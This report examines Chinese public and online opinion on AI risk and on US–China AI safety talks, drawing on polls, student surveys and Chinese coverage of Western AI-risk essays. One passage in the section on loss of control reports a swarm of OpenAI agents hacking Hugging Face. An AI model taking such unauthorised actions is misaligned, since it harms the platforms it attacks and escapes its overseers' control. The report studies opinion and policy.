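# Chinese public and online opinion on AI risk and on AI safety cooperation with the United States

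## What counts as Chinese opinion, and the talks it responds to

China and the United States make the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 their governments have talked, with long gaps, about the dangers of AI. Chinese public opinion on those dangers, and on working with Washington to reduce them, is distinct from what Beijing's diplomats say in the talks and harder to find out. Pollsters have often asked Chinese respondents whether they like and trust AI, but hardly ever about human extinction or an agreement with the United States. Censors also filter what people post about politics.

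### Four voices

Foreign accounts of what "China" thinks about AI usually draw on the views of one of four groups: survey respondents, ordinary social media users, tech commentators, or state media and official spokespeople.

Surveys are the only way to hear from people who would never post about AI, and they allow comparison between countries and years. But many international polls recruit respondents online, which leaves out many older and rural people, and foreign pollsters have to work through licensed Chinese firms. Respondents may also give a safe answer instead of their real view (preference falsification), for example if they think the government handles AI badly. And on a subject as remote as extinction, many people will have no settled opinion, so their answers will depend heavily on how the question is worded.

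Posts on the big platforms show what people bring up unprompted, and in what words. Weibo is a microblog, Zhihu a question-and-answer site, Bilibili a video site with a young audience, and WeChat a messaging app on which writers also run public accounts. On each of them, a small and unrepresentative share of users writes most of the posts. Platforms delete posts and decide which topics climb the trending lists, so a lack of posts on a subject may reflect indifference or deletion. Even a topic that trends without interference may have nothing to do with AI. When US President Donald Trump visited Shenzhen in November 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* highlighted a clip popular on Chinese social media of Trump drawing back the curtain of his limousine to look at the night sky. Some users took it as a sign of how safe he felt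 in China.

Tech commentators write for commercial sites and WeChat accounts, follow the American AI laboratories closely and explain them to Chinese readers. Their writing is the best evidence of how an informed minority argues, but weak evidence of how many people agree. Their outlets also carry material that should not be counted as the independent view of a Chinese tech writer. The business magazine Caixin ran a Chinese-language column by a foreign writer, Gilad Abiri, on what the two governments should discuss next (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). The financial news site Wallstreetcn reposts state television bulletins word for word.

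State media and spokespeople are good evidence of the government's position and of what it wants people to believe. They don't show whether people do believe it, although years of exposure presumably have some effect. Scholars at the leading universities fall somewhere between officials and commentators, because they talk to foreign reporters in their own names but on subjects where the authorities tolerate discussion.

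Two papers known in English as the Global Times are often confused. A subsidiary of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, publishes both. The Chinese one, *Huanqiu Shibao* (Huanqiu for short), dates from 1993 and takes a combative nationalist line for readers at home. The English one dates from 2009, has its own articles, and addresses foreigners. For example, its *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported the Shenzhen meeting and included a Fudan University dean's view that setbacks for Trump's party in the midterm elections had not changed his basic approach to China. The article offered reassurance to diplomats and investors, and Huanqiu may or may not have printed something similar that day. A quotation from the English paper therefore doesn't show what people in China read, still less what they thought of it.

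### AI catastrophe and loss of control

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death or human extinction. It could result from misuse, such as a group using an obedient AI system to help build a biological weapon, or from a system that escapes control.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. It need not end in catastrophe. Something close to it happened on a small scale in July 2026, when a swarm of about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was alarming but was not a disaster.

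The difference in scale matters for reading Chinese sources because the usual Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), covers both small and large cases. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China Central Television, used it in a Weibo post of 2 October 2026 on the agenda for the next US–China talks, which Wallstreetcn reposted as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account asks which kinds of model behaviour count as "serious" loss of control and what makes a risk "major", and argues that the two governments can coordinate little until they agree on the answers. It then discusses deadlines for reporting a model that has gone out of control or escaped, which make sense only for incidents short of extinction. A Chinese official or commentator who warns of *shikong* may therefore mean a runaway program that engineers will stop within hours.

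### The talks since 2023

Chinese leader Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed to start talks between their governments on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech news site Centrum.cz recalled this precedent in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

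Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and accounts of what they settled differ. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, a South China Morning Post report from July, wrote that the two countries had agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety following the summit, with few details announced. The Straits Times reported in September, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the leaders discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it. Most likely, both are right, and the leaders agreed in principle to talk but left the date, level and agenda for later. This is an inference, but it fits the Chinese government's count of the sessions, which begins in September.

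That session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy towards the United States, led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI in its headline but otherwise only in its last sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that four days later a Commerce Ministry spokesman described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but diplomats and security officials ran those talks, and the officials who negotiate tariffs now handle the subject.

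Bessent told reporters in New York that the dialogue already existed and that the two sides might meet again in about two months. He said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that such a system would require only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

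The leaders approved the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. They agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Sources date the announcement differently because the White House posted its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:30 p.m. on 25 September in Washington, when it was already 26 September in Beijing.

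The United States and China use different names for the dialogue. The US government calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Axios (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so the American name makes the talks sound more concerned with extinction than they are. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also used "artificial intelligence".

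On 8 October a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred him to "the competent authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The Yuyuan Tantian post gave more detail. It cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that both countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Besides shared definitions, the post called for rules on which incidents a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what follows if it fails to, and for more countries to have a say. Stephen Wu, the founder of an American investment fund, raised similar questions about the channel with the news agency AFP, asking whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end.

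On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him as saying that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences.

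Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The meeting produced little in writing on AI. In the Chinese readout, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out, and the Chinese readout does not mention military systems. Beijing has not confirmed the agreement, so Bessent's account is the only source for it.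 The two sides had still agreed to the incident channel only in principle, and its scope and workings remained unclear.

There is no confirmation that the promised November round took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported on 21 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*) that the two sides had set it for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. No other outlet is known to have given that date. On 24 November, Caixin still said only that the session was due in November.

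### Concession or responsibility

People in China can read this record in two ways. On one reading, cooperation on AI safety is a concession to American pressure. According to Bessent, Washington proposed the notification system. It did so while tightening its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, and on 1 December its Commerce Ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development, as reported in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Americans who call for restraint may also weaken their case with Chinese readers. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in a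 September essay that also warned against a Chinese lead.

On the other reading, China cooperates because a responsible major power helps to solve shared problems and write the rules. The summits offer this reading some support, because Xi was the one who asked for limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A government that was merely giving in would have little need to ask for more than the other side wants. Beijing might still do so for show, since calling for human control commits it to little while nobody has defined the term. The official text from Shenzhen presents the version more flattering to China, including Xi's appeal for human control but leaving out the chip rules.

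## What polls find about hopes and fears for AI

Chinese respondents are among the most favourable to AI in international polls. The limited polling on their views about extinction or a pause in AI development comes mainly from two older polls. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, ran one in 2023. The other, reported by Corvino and Li (2024) in *Survey*, covered only students at two universities.

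### General attitudes

The market research firm Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI every year since 2022. In its spring 2025 survey, more than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with less than 45% of Americans. These figures come from the magazine Asterisk, which cites the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed, the highest share of any country in the survey, according to Corvino and Li. Stanford HAI puts the rise since then at nine points.

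The Chinese data are less well documented than the rest. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. The index charts how many people in each of 30 countries trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. China is not on the chart, so the Chinese respondents were probably not counted in the 23,216. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data and may not have published them. The index also gives a figure of 27% for trust in China to regulate AI, but this measures opinion abroad, as the median across 25 countries in a Pew Research Center survey.

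Chinese respondents to the Ipsos survey were enthusiastic about AI, though some were nervous. China and Indonesia had the largest shares of people excited about AI products. Fewer than half of Chinese respondents said such products made them nervous, compared with 52% worldwide. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide, and more than 80% expected it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Chinese respondents were also more hopeful than most about AI's effect on their own jobs and the job market. None of these questions concerned AI systems that are more capable than their makers or that nobody can switch off.

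A survey of working life published in 2025 found similar results. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries. They measured trust by asking whether people rely on AI output when making decisions and feel comfortable giving AI tools the information the tools need. Asterisk reports that 73% of respondents in China were willing to trust AI at work in this sense and 88% used it deliberately. Both figures were around half for Americans.

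The Melbourne researchers recruited online, which Stanford HAI warns can over-represent educated, young and urban people in emerging economies. They found that differences between countries held up after they controlled for age and education. Those controls help correct for a panel with too many graduates, but not for any difference between older villagers who join online panels and those who never would. The ranking of countries may also be unreliable, because workers in countries such as India, Nigeria and China reported using AI more than workers in rich countries, whereas data on whole populations show AI use rising with national income.

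Chinese researchers have found a less positive trend. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, surveyed 4,000 people about AI in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. It chose 20 cities to represent 287 and filled quotas to match each city's population, but it sought urban internet users, so the results leave out rural residents. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements, and Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, converted the ratings to a 100-point scale. The scores are averages, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of people agreed.

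Agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell between the two rounds, and agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. The change was similar among younger and older people and among graduates and non-graduates. The score for attention to AI topics also fell, from 67.5 to 59.8, although facial recognition, smart home devices and other AI products had spread widely in between. The most widely followed recent AI news in 2023 was about fraudsters using the technology, which 49.4% of respondents had followed. Police had publicised a case that May in which a businessman in Fuzhou lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. As far as can be judged from the questions, the worry that grew over these four years was mostly about fraud, privacy and work.

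Respondents also became less sure of China's position. The score for the statement that Chinese AI ranks in the world's top tier fell from 70 to about 60, and more people agreed that it could not match American AI. Yang and Zhang attribute this change to the shock of American products such as ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but Sora cannot have influenced the answers because OpenAI first showed it in February 2024, after the survey. The answers also predate the success of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's in 2025 and may no longer hold.

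The Ipsos trend is upward and the academy's is downward, but they don't contradict each other. The periods overlap by only about a year, and a person can worry more about AI than before while still judging that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The Ipsos question measures only that judgment, not how large people think the benefits or drawbacks are.

An essay in Asterisk makes a broader complaint about such questions. People who call AI beneficial, or say they trust it, may like the technology, but they may also think it inevitable and dread being left behind. The essay compares this with learning English, which many Chinese people call beneficial because it stands for modernity and the future, even if they rarely use it. The academy's figures give the argument some support. Agreement with "I am anxious about not keeping up with technological development" rose markedly from 2019 to 2023,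 most of all among people over 35 and people without a degree. More than 60% of respondents in 2023 were actively learning about AI. Fear of falling behind is evidently common, but no pollster seems to have asked the same people about both this fear and their optimism in a way that would separate the two, so it is unknown how much of the optimism comes from the fear.

### What students said about extinction

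Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, from 18 to 20 April 2024. They ran the survey themselves, without official approval, and published the results in China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. They recruited students through each university's Treehole, an online forum open only to its current students, and received 1,028 valid responses, 510 from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking. Each respondent received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan (42 cents to $2.80) through WeChat, which stopped people from answering twice.

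About 60% of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, but Corvino and Li had estimated the same proportion beforehand from departmental announcements and other indirect sources, so they did not weight the results. They modelled their questions on American polls, mainly one by the research group Rethink Priorities, to allow comparison.

| Question | Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, late 2022 to 2023 |
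|---|---|---|
| Pause large AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities: 51% for, 25% against |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% for, 6% against | Harris-MITRE: 82% for. Rethink Priorities: 70% for, 21% against. Monmouth: 55% for, 41% against |
| AI could threaten humanity | 17% agree, 64% disagree | YouGov: 44% think AI causing extinction very or somewhat likely |
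| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 33% disagree | Rethink Priorities: 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| Worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% "somewhat or not at all" worried | Rethink Priorities: 72% worry little or not at all |

The summary at the top of the article wrongly gives support for regulation as 31%. The correct figure, 85.3%, is in the body.

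The students were much less inclined than Americans to see AI as a threat to humanity, but the size of the gap means little because the questions differ. In the English version of their survey, the students were asked how worried they are that machines with AI could eventually threaten the human race, but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that AI could pose an extinction-level threat. YouGov recorded how likely Americans thought extinction was. A student who thought extinction possible but remote might well have disagreed in the Beijing survey but answered "somewhat likely" to YouGov. Rethink Priorities, which asked about extinction within a set period, such as 10 or 50 years, got lower estimates from Americans than YouGov did.

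The students were more worried than the Americans about AI's effect on daily life. About 31% reported concern, and 49% fell into the calmer group, compared with 72% of Americans. The common summary that Chinese people worry less about AI therefore holds for the fate of humanity and for the balance of good and harm (80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm), but not for daily life.

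Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people, and 17% agreed that it could threaten humanity. At least a third of all the students must therefore have expected superhuman AI without agreeing that it could threaten humanity. Doubts about AI's future abilities therefore cannot fully explain the doubts about catastrophe at these universities. Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less likely than Peking students to expect it to become more intelligent than people.

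Support for a pause was also twice as common as agreement that AI could endanger humanity. At least 18% of all the students backed a pause without agreeing that it could. American campaigners have usually argued for a pause by warning of disaster. These students may have had other reasons, such as jobs, surveillance or simple caution, or they may have thought a small chance of disaster was reason enough.

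### The 2023 poll and what has followed

The Center for Long-Term AI, run by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already asked an all-Chinese sample about a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, had published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Corvino and Li report that 27.4% of the Chinese respondents supported such a pause and 5.65% supported stopping research on all large AI models for six months. If respondents had to choose one option, these figures add up to about a third who wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among students a year later.

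On a separate question, 90.81% of respondents said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. That question was less specific and mentioned no cost.

The center also asked Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covers everything from human-level AI to superintelligence. Three-quarters thought people could build it, but most expected it after 2050, and around 90% reportedly expected it after 2120. People who expect it that late have little reason to fear AI in their own lifetimes, even if they think it is dangerous in principle.

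Both polls are now old. The students answered a month before the Geneva talks and more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and companies in both countries have long since released models much more capable than GPT-4. It is unclear whether anyone has asked a Chinese sample the extinction question since these polls, and a newer poll could give quite different results.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, has between about 830 and 950 Chinese answers on each measure, on scales from 1 to 7. Agreement that machines must never decide over life and death without human control averaged 5.49, well above the midpoint of 4. Moral objections to the weapons themselves were weaker. Agreement averaged 4.80 that autonomous weapons violate basic moral norms and 4.98 that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Respondents were otherwise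 favourable to AI, with average agreement of 5.36 that it will greatly expand China's economy. Human control, which Xi asked for in Shenzhen, is thus a popular principle, but people can support it because they want someone held responsible for a killing, without expecting AI to escape control.

### Why students ranked AI both last and near the top

Corvino and Li asked the students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. The researchers also asked which risks from AI concerned the students most. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, both by number of first choices (26.64%) and when all the rankings were counted. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable, came second by first choices and third by all rankings.

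The students' answers are mostly consistent because the two questions involved different comparisons. In the extinction question, they compared AI with nuclear weapons, which already exist in the thousands, and with pandemics, which have killed millions. In the other question, they compared extinction with misinformation, inequality and bias. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of ending humanity can sensibly rank AI below nuclear war as a cause of extinction, and still rank extinction above biased hiring software as a danger of AI. The first question is also about likelihood, while the second is about concern, which depends partly on how bad the outcome would be.

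A minority of students could also have produced the high number of first choices for existential risk. About a quarter of students put surveillance first, and the rest were split among at least six other risks. If most of the 17% who thought AI could threaten humanity put existential risk first, that alone could have placed it second by first choices. But it also came third in the full ranking, so many other students must have ranked it fairly high. Some of them presumably thought extinction was very unlikely but too serious to rank near the bottom.

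American adults had also ranked AI last among the causes of extinction when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. The low rank therefore cannot explain why Chinese students differ from Americans on the threat from AI, and it is poor evidence that Chinese people are unusually indifferent to that threat.

### Why optimists want regulation

Four in five students expected AI to do more good than harm, and even more wanted the government to regulate it. Corvino and Li found this surprising because in other countries people who are optimistic about AI usually want less regulation.

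Support for regulation among optimistic students is surprising mostly if regulation is taken to mean slowing AI down. At least half of the students wanted regulation but did not back a six-month pause, so they must have had something else in mind. China began regulating AI in 2021, and by 2024 students had lived with such rules for years while Chinese AI products multiplied. Someone who enjoys those products but fears fraud and surveillance has good reason to want both more AI and more rules. The question was also easy to agree with because it did not specify an agency, a rule or any drawbacks. Up to 82% of Americans agreed with a similar statement, although far fewer Americans than Chinese students were optimistic about AI. When Monmouth University asked Americans about a specific federal agency instead, support was lower, at 55%.

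Confidence in the state may also make people more hopeful about AI. In Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, Stanford HAI found high hopes for AI alongside high trust in the government to regulate it. People who expect the authorities to deal with the harms have less reason to worry about them. China looks similar, but this is a guess without a Chinese figure on trust.

A better test would ask people to choose between regulation and progress. A survey by Ipsos and Google, published in 2026, asked whether it was more important to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect industries through regulation, but China is not among the 21 countries in the results. The 85% figure is therefore good evidence that students accepted a role for the state, but not that they would accept slower progress in return.

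### How far to trust the answers

The largest known problem with these polls is who answers them, and it is worst in the student survey. A random sample of 1,028 people would have a margin of sampling error of about three points, but these respondents were students who visited a particular forum on three days in April and chose to fill in a form about AI. Corvino and Li say their results can't be extended to the country. The students' views are still of interest because the group includes future officials and engineers.

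Translation adds some uncertainty. "Transformative AI", the English term for AI that would change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, has no natural Chinese equivalent, so Corvino and Li used "frontier AI" (*qianyan rengong zhineng*). Students may well have taken this to mean the best chatbots of 2024. Where the term appeared, it could have made the subject seem less drastic than in the American polls.

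Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads them. The Chinese answers in *Beyond Killer Robots* suggest this tendency. The sample that said machines must never decide over life and death also gave a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention an average of 4.98 out of 7 for appropriateness, again above the midpoint. Respondents may have seen battlefield defence as a special case, or they may have tended to agree with every statement. Such a tendency would inflate the 85% for regulation and the 80% for more good than harm, because both measured agreement with a statement. It cannot explain why 64% of the students rejected the claim about extinction, and if anything the true share was higher.

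Preference falsification is harder to detect, because the data don't show when a respondent is hiding a view. Researchers have tried to get round this with list experiments, which divide a sample at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones, so nobody has to say directly whether they agree with the sensitive one. If the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can then compare that estimate with the answers to a direct question to see how many people were hiding their view.

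Corvino and Li cite two studies of the problem, with differing results. Carter, Carter and Schick ran two list experiments in China, published in The China Quarterly in 2024, and found that direct questions overstate support for the Communist Party by a wide margin. Shen and Truex, writing in the British Journal of Political Science in 2021, found that people in many authoritarian countries declined to answer questions about their regime no more often than people in democracies did, which suggests that such questions frighten them less than outsiders suppose. The list experiments are the stronger evidence on China, since a frightened person may give a false answer because declining to answer could look suspicious. But they concerned loyalty to the Party, and the size of the overstatement they found can't be used to adjust answers about AI.

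Corvino and Li considered two of their survey questions politically sensitive. One was about regulation, and the other asked whether AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, which 61% of the students doubted. On both questions, the most popular answer matched government policy. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give a WeChat ID to be paid, and a cautious student might have wondered who could trace it. Even so, 85% supported regulation, so more than 35% of all the students would have to have answered insincerely for true support to fall below half. Americans, who didn't have that reason for caution, gave similar answers to the broadest version of the regulation question. The students also chose surveillance most often as a risk of AI, an awkward answer in a state that has put facial recognition cameras in its major cities, whereas students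 afraid to speak would more likely have chosen misinformation.

It is unclear which answer to the extinction question was politically safer. In 2023 Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a British summit, but the leadership was also promoting AI as a source of growth. A student in April 2024 could have agreed or disagreed that AI might threaten humanity without contradicting the government, so fear of the authorities probably didn't move the result far in either direction.

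## How warnings about AI catastrophe reach Chinese readers

Chinese readers come across warnings about AI catastrophe in summaries of Western essays, in talks by Chinese scientists, and in news reports of what Americans have said. Researchers have studied the summaries most closely. The summaries appear soon after the essays, and their writers usually take the warnings seriously but often leave out the passages about China.

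### From an American essay to a Chinese audience

On 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of advanced AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The next day AI Era (*Xinzhiyuan*), a WeChat account with millions of followers, posted a summary in Chinese. Wallstreetcn had a near-complete translation by 29 January. Threads about the essay on Zhihu drew nearly 280,000 views, and The Paper, a state-owned news site, also picked it up. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, found that other Western essays had spread in much the same way. AI Era or a similar account, Synced, explains the text, commercial sites republish the explanation, and Zhihu users argue about it. State media take part only occasionally.

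"AI 2027" had taken this route in April 2025. In this scenario, written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, American and Chinese companies race to build superintelligence, and in one of two endings AI wipes out humanity. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examines nine Chinese items from the first few days after its release. AI Era posted its article less than a day after the scenario came out. The commercial site Sina Finance then carried the article, followed by The Paper.

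AI Era's headline described "AI 2027" as 76 pages long, but the original has 71. Other Chinese pieces repeat the mistake, so some of their writers probably copied from AI Era or from each other. If the first big account to cover a warning leaves something out, later versions may therefore omit it too.

Zhihu users relied less on the summaries. Their main thread on "AI 2027" had 155,480 views within days, and they discussed topics that AI Era had left out, such as American chip controls and the scenario's hostile portrayal of China. Many of them had probably read the English original, which was accessible in China without special software. The only full Chinese translation the researchers found had 105 views.

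### The study of four essays

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, began the broadest study of this coverage during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays that all predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Likely total readership | Share mentioning US–China competition |
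|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its dominance through an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter each other from developing superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A US–China race leads to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
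| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | Powerful AI brings several kinds of risk, which people can defend against | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

Only 43% of all the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The percentages suggest that roughly half of the 19 articles on the first two essays mentioned it, assuming each article covered only one essay. That is a low share for essays about American dominance and deterrence between states, though 19 articles is a small number.

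Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more than 100,000. Major tech and financial outlets covered all four essays. The only state-affiliated coverage came from The Paper, which reported on "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and a state-backed think tank, which discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". "Situational Awareness" attracted a second wave of articles about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money, rather than because of interest in safety.

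Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. He describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic engagement, and some of his examples are sympathetic. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the most vocal supporters of export controls against China. A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car discussing where to eat, unaware that the front has already gone over a cliff. But a neutral summary is weaker evidence of sympathy, because its writer may agree with the warning, doubt it, or simply know that it will attract readers.

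The study also counts articles and views, not beliefs. Someone who opens an article may not finish it, and the same person may open several. Even if every view came from a different person, a million views would represent fewer than one in a thousand people in China. These readers follow technology or finance, so they may react differently from the general public.

Duff argues that a small audience could still matter, because commentators at AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers and key employees of Chinese AI companies. This is plausible, but counting articles can't establish it. He published in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Amodei's September essay drew a more hostile response.

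### What writers and editors removed

Some changes to Amodei's essay were small. An account called Guixing GenAI (硅星GenAI) discussed his fear that someone could misuse AI to seize power but didn't mention the Chinese government, which he had named. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities".

AI Era went further with "AI 2027", leaving out the scenario's mid-2026 entry, in which China wakes up to the race. AI Era's timeline skips from early 2026, when AI automates programming, to late 2026, when it replaces some jobs. Liu Pangpang, a blogger on Tencent News, kept the mid-2026 entry and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule. But like AI Era, he left out the rivalry between American and Chinese companies that drives the plot.

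A Bilibili video shows how hard it can be to tell whether a cut was political. The uploader subtitled the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the "AI 2027" authors. The missing part includes a section on the race with China, but also one on misaligned AI. The researchers suspected an editorial preference for less sensitive topics, but the uploader may simply have grown tired of subtitling.

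Wallstreetcn's translation of Amodei's essay is a clearer case. Duff found that it omitted the paragraph singling out the party as a threat. The English version, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test! Anthropic CEO warns* (2026), appears to have been translated back from the Chinese, since it renders "adolescence" as "puberty". Amodei lists those he fears might use AI to seize power, "in order of severity", and without the paragraph on the party, this version of the list begins with democratic countries. A reader who had not seen the original could conclude that Amodei worries most about governments like his own.

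The Chinese version of the same chapter also drops mass surveillance from Amodei's list of tools that could help a dictatorship. The list contains only autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic planning, but a later passage refers back to mass surveillance as a fourth item. The Chinese version also leaves out his remark that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the party's AI-enabled repression. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, quotes the remark from the original.

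The English version still contains other passages that Beijing would dislike. Amodei suggests that drones could be crucial in defending Taiwan. He also says that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips and that there is no reason to boost its AI industry. Wallstreetcn's own introduction mentions his call for strict chip controls. The editors evidently considered it more dangerous to publish criticism of the party and its methods of control than an argument for holding back Chinese industry.

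### Self-censorship or a sense of what readers want

Duff thinks individual writers and editors, not the state, made most of these choices. The originals remained accessible, and some Chinese sources openly discussed the passages about China, which would be surprising if the authorities had issued a general order. The researchers who studied "AI 2027" also attributed most of the changes to self-censorship, though they could not rule out instructions from above for AI Era's article.

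Writers on WeChat have good reason to be careful, because software can remove even private messages. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a user who joked to a colleague about a remark by Xi on immortality. The message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. The owner of an account with millions of followers has much more to lose by publishing a paragraph about party repression.

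Duff also suggests that editors were following their readers, who are more interested in new technology than in geopolitics. This could explain why a short summary leaves out the US–China race and why so few outlets covered "Superintelligence Strategy", though that essay's subject was also more sensitive. It may also help explain the gap between 60% and 18%. A writer can hardly retell "AI 2027" without the race, but a summary of Amodei's essay can describe AI that escapes control, biological weapons and unemployment without mentioning China.

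Self-censorship probably explains the changes involving the party better than reader interest does. Cutting one paragraph from a translation of nearly 20,000 words hardly makes it more entertaining, and replacing "CCP" with "large state entities" does not make it shorter. Zhihu users were also eager to argue about China's role in "AI 2027", so the subject did interest readers. Many of the vaguer omissions could have either cause.

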